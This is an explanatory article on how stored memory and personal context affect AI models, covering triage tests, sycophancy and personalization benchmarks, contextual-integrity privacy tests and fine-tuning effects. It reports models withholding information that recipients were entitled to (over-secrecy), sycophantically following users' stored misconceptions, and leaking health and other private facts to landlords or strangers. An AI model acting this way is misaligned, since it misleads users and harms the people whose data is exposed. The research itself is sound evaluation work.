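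A relative's opinion is often worth asking about, because the relative may have seen the patient or may just be hoping for the best. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool cases in which family or friends sometimes played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Two levels of urgency were acceptable in each of these cases, so a shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. The tool couldn't ask what the remarks were based on, because the prompt told it to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for clarification. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect, but the test recorded so few relevant errors that it could have missed a sizeable effect.

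In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the study's cases to six newer models and let them answer in their own words. On the four emergency cases, 60% of the answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. This is closer to how a clinician works, but a single-message test can't show whether the models would have used the patient's reply well. Half of the answers also recommended same-day care when the study's physicians wanted the patient to go to an emergency department immediately.

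Suicidal intent calls for a referral whatever else the message contains. In one of the original study's cases, a person had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 attempts when it received only the symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs. In a different case, adding such measurements raised the number of crisis messages from seven to 16.

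## Assistants that remember the user

The patients in those tests typed the distracting details themselves. An assistant with stored memory also adds details the user shared earlier and may have forgotten. This saves people from repeating themselves, but the model must then work out which details matter to the current question.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose a cello teacher asks an assistant in March to plan her lessons, and says that antibiotics always clear up her colds. The assistant plans the lessons and explains that antibiotics don't work against cold viruses. In June she starts a new chat and asks what to take for a cold. A typical memory system carries information from the first chat to the second in four steps.

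| Step | What the system does | The cello teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A language model reads the March chat and writes short facts about the user | "Teaches the cello" and "Believes antibiotics help with colds" |
| Save | The system stores the facts under her account | Both facts outlast the chat |
| Retrieve | When a new question comes in, the system searches for facts that match it | The June question matches the belief about colds |
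| Insert | The system adds the matching facts to the prompt | The model reads her belief along with her question |

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT can save a fact after any message, while Claude saves facts at the end of a session. Judging by prompts that people have extracted, chat products usually insert the whole list of memories into every new chat rather than searching it.

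In this example, the system has saved the teacher's mistake and lost the correction.

### The PRISK experiment

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how personal context changes a model's answers. Using their test, PRISK, released in August 2026, they put questions to 13 models in four conditions: no personal context, a profile of the user, retrieved memories, and both the profile and memories. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and a stated preference. The memories came from invented earlier chats on subjects close to the question, but did not help answer it. For example, a user who works in catering and once enjoyed the food in Paris asks about the causes of the French Revolution.

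PRISK measures irrelevant personalization, which means bringing in personal facts that the answer doesn't need. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained to a retired police officer how GDP differs from GNP, then compared GDP to crime statistics because of his old job. PRISK also measures sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. One user disliked German idealist philosophy and asked for an assessment of Hegel. GPT-5.4 granted that Hegel was a towering figure, but it cited the user's "stated preference" and called his reputation inflated. For both measures, another model, GPT-5.1, judged each answer on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which the researchers converted to a 100-point scale:

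(score − 1) / 4 × 100

The third measure tests whether personal context narrows the options a user hears about. For one request for advice, the researchers pooled the answers models gave to 50 invented users and found 13 distinct options. A judge model considered all 13 useful to one particular user. With that user's profile, Gemini 2.5 Flash offered three of them:

3 / 13 = 23%

Without the profile it offered six, or 46%, so the profile halved this user's options. The effect varies from person to person. Another user got six options with a profile and five without.

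The table shows the average scores of the 13 models. Higher is better in every column.

| Personal context | Avoiding irrelevant personal facts | Useful options included | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Retrieved memories | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| Drop from none to both | 45.9 | 41.7 | 61.7 |

Wang and colleagues report the bottom row as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are drops in percentage points on the 100-point scales, calculated before rounding. The middle figure is a share of the useful options. The other two are drops in the judge's average scores, not the percentages of answers that contained an irrelevant fact or were sycophantic. On the judge's original scale, the average score fell from 5.0 to 3.2 for irrelevant facts and from 4.5 to 2.0 for sycophancy.

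The profile caused most of the irrelevant remarks. Retrieved memories alone rarely led to them, perhaps because a separate check first decided whether the question called for a search. The profile was included every time, which is closer to how chat products seem to work. Models also differed widely when given both kinds of context, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant facts and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 15.6. Factual accuracy changed little, and a profile lowered scores on standard tests by at most 4.3%.

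The best evidence of sycophancy comes from a further experiment. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile and asked the same question, the answer flipped in 94.8% of cases. The sycophancy score is less convincing. Three models scored only 49 to 55 without personal context, when they had no preference to agree with, so the judge must also have been penalising something else. Six people checked a sample of 102 judgements and accepted between 84% and 90% of them on average, depending on the measure. But they were reviewing verdicts the judge had already reached and explained, and people are more likely to accept a verdict than to reach the same one independently.

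Wang and colleagues also found that the missing options followed stereotypes. When users asked how to earn extra income, models steered those aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. The models were less likely to suggest that people in poor health try consulting. This analysis covered a single question with 42 possible answers. With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance.

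### Stored memories compared with the full chat

A model can become more sycophantic during a conversation even without a memory system. Wang and colleagues report that Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) found this in a study with human participants, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. So a fair test of stored memory has to compare its effect with that of the chat it came from.

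Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, made this comparison with a test called MIST, which they published in June 2026. They took 598 questions on science, medicine and morality, and had a model invent a plausible misconception that would lead someone to a wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short chat in which the user voiced the misconception. Finally, the model under test answered the original question after reading nothing, the whole chat, or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. The researchers took the questions that the model answered correctly with no context and counted how often it switched to the answer the user favoured. These are the percentages for GPT-5.2:

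| What the model read first | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat runs) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The whole chat | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The moral questions came from a collection that leaves out controversial norms, so the model wasn't just respecting a reasonable difference of opinion. Each question had two possible answers, and with Mem0's memories GPT-5.2 got only 55.7% right, slightly better than chance. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge to weigh against the user's belief.

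The researchers mainly blame extraction. Mem0 reduced each moral chat to about 47 tokens taken from what the user had written, so any correction by the assistant tended to be lost, as it was for the cello teacher. To test this, they had the assistant argue with the user instead of supporting them. Sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, which seems to keep some of what the assistant says, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When users accepted the correction and took back their mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

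Extraction is only part of the cause. Models also seem to defer more to text presented as memories of the user, even when nothing is missing from it. Averaged across the memory systems, sycophancy on the moral questions was 31.2% when the prompt presented the extracted text as memories and 20.0% when it presented the same text as chat. With the full chat, sycophancy was 21.4% when the chat was labelled as memories and 12.6% under a minimal prompt.

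Shortening a chat isn't harmful in itself either. Sycophancy was lower with ordinary model-written summaries of the chats than with extracted memories at every length the researchers tried, and shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones. A summary can record in a single sentence both that the teacher believes in antibiotics and that the assistant corrected her.

All of these chats were simulated. Human raters found most of them at least partly realistic, but only 38% of the science and medicine chats were rated "very realistic" by at least one of four raters, compared with 96% of a sample of real chats.

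### Attention to the wrong facts

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. Their 1,700 tests draw on long dialogues involving 20 people and cover irrelevant remarks, sycophancy and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Unlike the PRISK figures, these are percentages of the starting score. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 83.1 to 46.3 with Mem0, a drop of 36.8 points, or 44.3%.

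The problem arose partly because the memory systems returned memories even when none matched the question. The models then gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention, on average, as each token of the question. This fits the pattern of answers drifting towards the user's biography, though it doesn't prove that the memories caused the bad answers.

Better matching of memories to questions wouldn't solve this. Some questions resembled a user's stored interests but weren't about the user, so the memories matched them closely. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on these than on questions with no connection to the memories.

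Pulipaka and colleagues tested how 18 models handle memories from a part of the user's life that is irrelevant to the question. They call the problem cross-domain leakage, though nothing reaches a third party. One common mistake was to apply the user's traits to someone else. For example, a vegetarian who asks what to cook for a colleague might get only vegetarian dishes. The models did worst when memories about education were paired with questions about health. When the researchers gave each question another user's memories instead, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the specific memories caused the failures.

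The median model failed 53% of these tests and 97.8% of those for sycophancy. Neither figure estimates how often users see such failures. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a test if even one of its three answers was bad. If a model gives a bad answer half the time, its chance of failing is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

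Comparisons between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the tests for leakage, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 failed 91%. The automated judge's ranking of eight models was also close to a human ranking.

### Too little personalization

A model that ignored every memory would pass all these tests, but it would also suggest a walnut cake to a user with a nut allergy. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "under-personalization" for ignoring a stored preference when the request depends on it.

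Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 tests in which the model needed its memories. GPT-4o failed only 13% of the leakage tests, but it failed 53% of the tests that needed memory. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the leakage tests and 2% of the tests that needed memory, so a model can use helpful memories without misusing many others.

Memory can correct a model as well as mislead it. In one version of MIST, the user was right and the assistant supported them. On the moral questions that GPT-5.2 had first answered incorrectly, it then answered correctly 87% of the time with Mem0's memories and 72% of the time with the full chat. There were only about ten such questions, so the difference is uncertain.

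People also seem to like personal answers, or at least not to mind them. Annotators in PRISK rated usefulness from 1 to 5. On questions that needed no personal facts, answers written with both profile and memories averaged 3.6, compared with 3.1 for answers written with neither. On advice questions, where personal context had removed about half of the useful options, the rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.3. The small drop could mean that narrowing does little harm, since three well-chosen suggestions may serve someone better than thirteen. It could also mean that people don't notice what an answer leaves out.

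In tests by Feng and colleagues, most errors came from too much personalization, and under-personalization was rare. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. People correctly ignored such irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though the prompt told them to check whether the preference applied.

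The apparent conflict with GPT-4o's 53% may come from differences between the tasks. Feng and colleagues' simplest tests gave the model one preference, which is hard to miss. Most of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests required the model to combine several facts from a list of about ten, and it failed if it used only some of the required facts. Assistants may store hundreds of memories about a real user, so models could miss even more of them in practice.

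### Fixes at each step

In MIST, Bensal and colleagues replaced the facts Mem0 extracts with summaries that covered both the user and the assistant and were about a fifth of the length of the chat. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of remembering long conversations rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. But the system has no way to update the summaries, so if the cello teacher changed her mind in May, it would hold two summaries that disagree.

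Stricter retrieval reduces leakage and sycophancy, but only by giving up most of the benefit of memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.6 to the question, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on tests that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to switching memory off.

Another approach keeps all the memories but groups them under headings such as health, work and family. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models using PersistBench. When the system could add its own headings, leakage fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%, and models missed slightly fewer useful memories. Sycophancy stayed near 95%. This is unsurprising, because the teacher's belief about antibiotics would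 be filed under "health", where a model would look when she asks about a cold.

Even the smaller benefit may depend on the system. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of grouping with five memory systems and found that leakage rose by 1 to 2.5 points. Those systems had already searched for matching memories, so there may have been less left to sort under headings.

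Other methods leave the memories unchanged and prompt the model to consider how to use them. In PRISK, models first assessed whether the personal facts were necessary and then answered. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant facts rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The method helped less with deeper problems. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal context.

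Feng and colleagues use the wording of a request as a clue to what the user wants. Their method, RP-Reasoner, considers several possible intentions, such as following a stored preference or ignoring it, and ranks them using Bayes' rule:

P(intention | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intention, memory) × P(intention | memory)

For each possible intention, the model predicts what a user with that intention would have typed and compares it with the actual request. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep audio counts against using that preference. The method handled every preference correctly in 73% of problem cases from a commercial assistant, compared with 48% with no special instruction and 13% with a reminder to check relevance. Because these cases were all known failures, the result doesn't show how many good answers the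 method would make worse.

Ning and colleagues argue that filtering out bad memories can't be enough, because accurate and relevant ones can mislead too. On what appear to be 75 questions with only such memories, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every newly wrong answer followed the memory. In their example, an assistant that remembers the user is a cardiologist has good reason to explain a new guideline in technical terms, but not to favour the treatment the user prefers when the patient's results support another. Bensal and colleagues' results also suggest that filtering isn't enough, since most of the small classifiers they trained to predict which memories would lead to wrong answers did poorly.

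MemAdapter, the method Ning and colleagues propose, limits what each memory may influence. It generates hypothetical tasks in which the memory might come up, determines what the memory could justify in each, and applies those limits to the current question. On the PersistBench tests, it lowered the sycophancy failure rate from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%, depending on the memory system. This was the largest improvement in their comparison, but models still failed more than half of these deliberately difficult tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, gains on another test were often small, and with some memory systems the model became worse at using memories for legitimate personalization.

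Training might reduce the need for these extra steps. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models with separate rewards for aims such as resisting pressure, staying consistent and being correct. Sycophancy fell on every measure. It also fell by up to 17 points on a test whose prompts suggest an answer to the model, a form of pressure that the training didn't include. This gives some hope that the resistance would extend to stored beliefs, but the cello teacher isn't pressuring the assistant in June. Her belief is in the context, next to true and useful facts about her. Training for this case would have to reward models for using the helpful memories as well as penalise them for following the mistaken ones, or they might learn to ignore both.

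## Stored personal facts that reach the wrong recipient

Most of the harm in those tests occurred between the user and the assistant. But assistants also write to other people on a user's behalf, and may pass a stored fact to somebody who shouldn't have it.

Suppose a user tells her AI assistant in spring that she has had a seizure and asks whether a new medication could have caused it. In autumn, she asks it to write two messages, one to a neurologist she hasn't met and one asking her landlord to renew the lease. The assistant should mention the seizure to the neurologist but not to the landlord. However, its memory system holds only the line "Had a seizure in April", which doesn't specify who should be told.

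### Contextual integrity

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or renting a home. To compare a flow with those norms, one has to specify five things about it.

| Parameter | Message to the neurologist | Message to the landlord |
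|---|---|---|
| Subject (the person the information is about) | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user, through her assistant | The user, through her assistant |
| Recipient | A doctor treating her | The owner of her flat |
| Type of information | Date and length of a seizure | Date and length of a seizure |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, for her treatment | No duty of confidence |

The two messages differ in their recipient and terms, which is enough to make one normal and the other a breach. Consent is the best-known kind of term, but others include confidentiality, a legal duty to report, and a sale.

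Under this theory, whether a fact is appropriate to share depends partly on who receives it, so facts can't simply be sorted into private and public ones. Landlords expect tenants to give details of their finances, and Nissenbaum uses this as an example of sharing that doesn't violate privacy. The user's salary could therefore go in the message about the lease, but it would be out of place in the one to the neurologist. The theory also distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Hiding the seizure from the neurologist wouldn't protect the user's privacy and might harm her health.

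Nissenbaum's five parameters may not be enough. If the user asks the landlord to replace the bath with a shower because a seizure in a bath can be fatal, some mention of her health becomes reasonable, though "I need a shower for medical reasons" would probably be enough. The sender and recipient are the same as before, but the landlord will use the information for a different purpose. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

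This theory favours settled norms by default, but they can still be wrong. Nissenbaum would judge them by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of health care. The same reasoning sometimes favours sharing against a patient's wishes, as when health officials need to trace an infectious disease. She concedes that critics may find her trust in settled norms naive, because powerful people strongly influence which norms become settled.

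### Forty-six tasks and 147 facts

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) turned the theory into a test of assistants with stored memory. The researchers generated ten fictional adults, each with about 147 stored facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. Each adult had about 46 tasks that named a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. The model read all the stored facts and wrote the message.

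The test needs a label for every pairing of a fact with a task, which is far too many for people to do by hand, so the researchers used GPT-5. They had it play three kinds of person known from privacy surveys, one protective of personal data, one pragmatic and one unconcerned. They kept a label only when all three agreed, every time, that the fact was necessary or that it was inappropriate. The average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones, and the remaining 56 or so were not scored.

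Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, counting all of a user's tasks and five attempts at each.

| Model | Violation rate (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4 | 54.0 |
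| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

The 69.1% is the share of facts that Qwen leaked at least once in the roughly 230 messages it wrote for each user, not the share of messages that leaked something. Repetition raises the figure, as it does in PersistBench, where one bad answer out of three counted as a failure. A fact with a 1% chance of leaking in each message has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages and an 87% chance in 200. Small risks add up in the same way for a person who uses an assistant every day.

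GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. Repeating every task five times raised it to 25.1%, so the model must have leaked different facts when given the same request again. Users can therefore learn little about what the next draft will contain by checking one. Few people send five versions of a message, though, so 9.6% is a better estimate of what one user would experience over 40 tasks.

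Some leaks were bizarre. In a message negotiating a lease, a model gave the landlord the date on which the tenant's nursing licence was suspended. Another message, meant to explain symptoms to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. Other leaks were less obvious, because models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details within it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones.

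Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that models often reduce violations by sharing less of what the recipient needs. GPT-4o fits that pattern, but the rest of the table shows little trade-off. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen, and its violation rate was little more than a third of Qwen's. Mistral did badly on both measures. The comparison may overstate GPT-5's performance, because GPT-5 was scored against its own labels.

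The scoring counted a fact as revealed only if the message explicitly stated its whole value, so hints did not count, and a rounded income probably earned no credit for completeness. The prompt, modelled on ChatGPT's, stated that the memories "should be considered" in constructing a response, which may have encouraged models to use too many.

Hannoon and colleagues, who chose a different test for their work on grouping memories, say that many of the memories make sense only alongside others in the same profile. They also found that much of the released data had no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may be for pairings deliberately left unscored.

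In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts in memory constant for five of the users and gradually added ones that were inappropriate to share. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while the completeness of its messages stayed the same.

### What real assistants keep

Real assistants hold this kind of material. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested it under European privacy law. The data included 2,050 stored memories, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84 of these memories followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something, so the system had saved the other 96% without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "store", and may have missed some that were phrased differently.

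About 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. About 35% of users had health information in their memories. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's documentation, which states that ChatGPT should not save sensitive facts unless the user asks. But the study's percentages imply that only about 90 entries concerned health, so users may have asked ChatGPT to save some of them. The percentages are also approximate, because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and human annotators who checked 100 of them for personal data agreed with it 74% of the time.

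Users can't rely on an assistant's list of saved memories to learn what it has stored about them. In June and July 2026, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants with ordinary conversations from two invented people, each with 83 personal facts. ChatGPT kept 81% of the facts and Claude kept 31%. The lists that users can inspect showed a smaller share of the facts than the assistants revealed when asked about each one, by about 21 percentage points on average. Gemini and Copilot listed none of the facts, although they had kept 34% and 40%.

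Deleting all chats and memories helped, but not completely. Two days later, ChatGPT still revealed the right fact in 27% of its answers to direct questions. Gemini revealed nothing in the same test, but it revealed a few facts under other kinds of questioning. The sample was small, with two invented people on free accounts, and companies change these systems often.

Jarin and colleagues also tested Gemini, a commercial product that could send email by itself. It put 71% of the stored facts into an email to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. Gemini protected official identifiers much better, but revealing a miscarriage can do more damage than revealing a phone number. The researchers designed the requests to draw facts out, so the experiment shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen in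 normal use.

### Disclosures that travel

Disabled people often have to tell an assistant about their health to get a useful answer. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants and what happens to that information afterwards. The study can't show how common an experience is, but it gives details that an experiment with invented profiles would miss.

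When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, half of the participants first described an instruction rather than a diagnosis. One blind user mentioned a screen reader and asked for fewer asterisks. Another participant told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair to get suggestions for accessible outings, but never named the condition because the task didn't require it. On their own, these users came close to following contextual integrity. Diagnoses came up mainly in medical questions, or when people hoped that naming a condition would save them from listing all its consequences.

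Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining themselves again. But some also found stored facts turning up where they didn't belong. One participant, P2, kept a nutrition persona separate from the rest of an assistant. When P2 asked the assistant where to have dinner with a friend, it objected that the place didn't suit the diet. "I'm not asking the diet one!" P2 told the interviewer. The assistant had also stored the fact that caregivers help P2 in the mornings, and it now ends its advice about drinking water with a reminder to have them loosen the bottle cap. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had recorded a client's details as the participant's own.

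Nobody else received the information in these cases, but they still fit the theory because memory changed the terms of transmission. The participants shared a fact for one task, and the system applied it to all their tasks. The client's details are a different problem, because a system that attributes a fact to the wrong person can't follow any norm that depends on whom the fact is about.

Taheri and colleagues also found that participants differed in which recipient they had in mind. Six thought mainly of the assistant, which doesn't judge them, and disclosed more to it than to people. Three thought mainly of the company that stores the conversation, and disclosed less. Similarly, in a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which the study cites, about 60% of respondents preferred having an AI tool rather than a person read them sensitive documents if the tool neither saved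 nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the tool if a technology company would receive the images.

Eight participants discussed a remedy in which users mark each message as one to remember or forget, and four of them rejected it. P2 objected that nobody can say in advance when a fact will matter. A fixed filter fails on patients' messages for the same reason. Others preferred to see what the assistant had stored, limit how long it kept things, or have it explain why it was bringing up something from the past. P2 keeps separate accounts, because undoing a mix-up takes more work than repeating an instruction.

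### Withholding what the recipient needs

An assistant that avoids leaks by revealing nothing also fails to tell the neurologist about the seizure. In *PRIVACYBENCH*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured both leaking and withholding too much. They simulated four communities with 48 people and almost 32,000 documents, including emails, chats and purchase histories. The documents contained secrets, each with a list of people allowed to know it. One secret was a 1980s-themed surprise party for somebody's partner, Alex.

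The assistant under test answered messages in the user's name, retrieving documents as it went. Another model played an acquaintance and tried for up to ten rounds to learn the secret, by asking directly or by steering the conversation towards it. Leakage is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant told the whole secret to someone who wasn't supposed to know. Over-secrecy is the percentage in which it withheld the secret from someone who was supposed to know. The table gives both rates for direct questions, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the assistant to protect the user's secrets.

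| Model | Leakage, ordinary prompt | Leakage, privacy prompt | Over-secrecy, ordinary prompt | Over-secrecy, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.1 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6 | 18.1 | 45.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7 | 0.5 | 33.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.3 | 6.8 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6 | 10.1 | 62.0 | 32.9 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models that leaked the most also tended to withhold the most, so they differed in more than how cautious they were. Gemini told the most secrets to the wrong people and also kept the most from the right ones. Its main difficulty must therefore have been working out who was allowed to know what.

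In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (November 2026) compared memory systems in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote outgoing messages for 729 tasks, using whatever the memory system gave it. The tasks involved 1,914 details that the messages should not reveal and 2,110 that they could. Leakage is the share of the first group that the messages revealed, and coverage is the share of the second that they included. Another model judged whether each message was helpful. All figures are percentages.

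| Memory system | Leakage | Tasks with any leak | Coverage | Helpful | Helpful with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 2.9 | 26.5 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| Stored text given to the model directly | 50.8 | 69.0 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 29.1 |
| Mem0 | 50.2 | 68.9 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| Letta | 45.5 | 62.3 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 23.2 |
| HippoRAG | 53.3 | 71.7 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 26.8 |
| MilaMem | 35.3 | 57.6 | 63.1 | 74.9 | 30.9 |
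| MilaMem with a privacy filter | 16.7 | 31.8 | 57.5 | 70.1 | 46.0 |

The model leaked the fewest private details, 1.2%, when it had no memory system, because it had almost nothing to reveal. About two thirds of its messages in that condition weren't helpful. A model that read everything and then declined to write the message would have a similarly low leak rate, so the rate means little unless coverage is reported with it.

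The last column combines the two. Having no memory still scores better than every unfiltered system, since HippoRAG's messages were nearly always helpful but usually leaked a personal detail. The measure is strict, because one leaked detail is enough to fail an otherwise good message. Someone might reasonably prefer HippoRAG for writing to an old friend but not to an employer.

### Instructions and filters

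A simple instruction to protect secrets helped most models in *PRIVACYBENCH*. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that, across both styles of questioning, average leakage fell from 15.8% to 5.1% and over-secrecy from 35.7% to 27.8%. The simple averages of the models' scores improved by a similar amount, with leakage falling from 16.2% to 6.1%. The instruction seems to have made most models take more account of who was asking, which would explain why both kinds of mistake became rarer.

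Two models were exceptions to the average results. Kimi-K2 leaked more under direct questioning after the instruction. The instruction mostly made GPT-5-Nano withhold more information. It leaked less, but its over-secrecy rose from 23.9% to 38.4% when the acquaintance approached the subject indirectly.

In CIMemories, instructions worked less well. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 three prompts with different degrees of caution, and whenever violations fell, completeness fell too. This was partly to be expected, because the strictest prompt told the model to leave out anything it possibly could, even if it might help. But a milder prompt that asked only for necessary information had a similar effect. The task is also harder than protecting a surprise party, because the model has to pick out about seven facts from 147 for each message rather than recognise one secret. But letting a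 Qwen model reason before writing reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

Instructions to the writing model don't change what the memory system retrieves. In *PRIVACYBENCH*, the search returned a document containing the secret in about 62% of turns with someone who shouldn't know it, with or without the privacy prompt. In each of those turns, the model had to withhold the secret.

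The filter in the last row of the *HEAMS* table acts earlier. A separate model checks each retrieved memory against the task and passes on sensitive information only if the task clearly needs it. This cut the share of tasks with a leak from 57.6% to 31.8%, while helpful messages fell by only 4.8 points. The remaining leaks mean the filter still makes many mistakes. Each result comes from a single run.

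Asking an assistant to forget a fact is even less dependable. In the same study, MilaMem carried out 47% of deletion requests, Letta 19% and the other three systems none. No system made more than 4% of the corrections that users asked for. Some of these systems can delete a record by its number or exact text but can't act on a request in ordinary language, so a better interface might solve part of the problem.

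### Discretion lost through fine-tuning

A model that handles personal facts well may stop doing so after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, each with two good replies. In one reply, the assistant asked for permission before looking through emails or files. In the other, it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. None of the replies violated privacy.

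They trained copies of the same models on each set and then tested them on PrivacyLens, a collection of 493 situations in which a model must choose what to share. Models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy. Models trained to take information without asking lost 70% on average, so a model that had been right 90% of the time would fall to 27%. These models disclosed personal facts to strangers, although all their training was set in an imaginary office.

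Whether that training was harmless is debatable. The second set of replies rewarded models for using personal information without checking, so it isn't surprising that the habit spread. Two other datasets are better evidence, because the researchers didn't design them to teach anything about access to information. Training on sympathetic conversations about emotional situations lowered PrivacyLens accuracy by 24% in GPT-4o mini and 20% in GPT-4.1 mini. Customer support conversations lowered it by 17% and 19% respectively, while school maths problems had no measurable effect.

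The usual tests of safety and general knowledge would not have caught the change. In the models trained on sympathy and customer support, scores on a test of harmful requests moved by 2% at most, and general knowledge scores held steady or improved. Goel, Emde and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the features associated with privacy were more fragile under fine-tuning than those needed for the task.

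The size of the loss depends a good deal on the test. Models trained to use information without asking lost an average of 15% on CIMemories, far less than the 70% on PrivacyLens. The experiments used older models, mostly from OpenAI, so current ones may do better or worse. But a company that adapts a model for customer support can check this fairly easily by running the same privacy test before and after the training.

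## Personal facts inferred from scattered details

In most of those tests, the system had a record of the secret. An assistant can also disclose a private fact that nobody told it, because several harmless details can together reveal that fact.

Suppose a woman uses an assistant for her diary, groceries and travel, and hasn't told anyone that she is pregnant. Assume that 1 in 30 women like her is pregnant, and that each detail below is five times as common among pregnant women as among others. The last column gives the chance that she is pregnant, given that detail and the ones above it.

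| Stored detail | Another explanation | Chance of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 3% |
| A clinic appointment every four weeks | Physiotherapy | 15% |
| No wine in the weekly grocery order | A month without alcohol | 46% |
| A question about whether a cheese is pasteurised | A pregnant guest | 81% |

Each detail multiplies the odds of pregnancy by five:

(1 / 29) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 4.3

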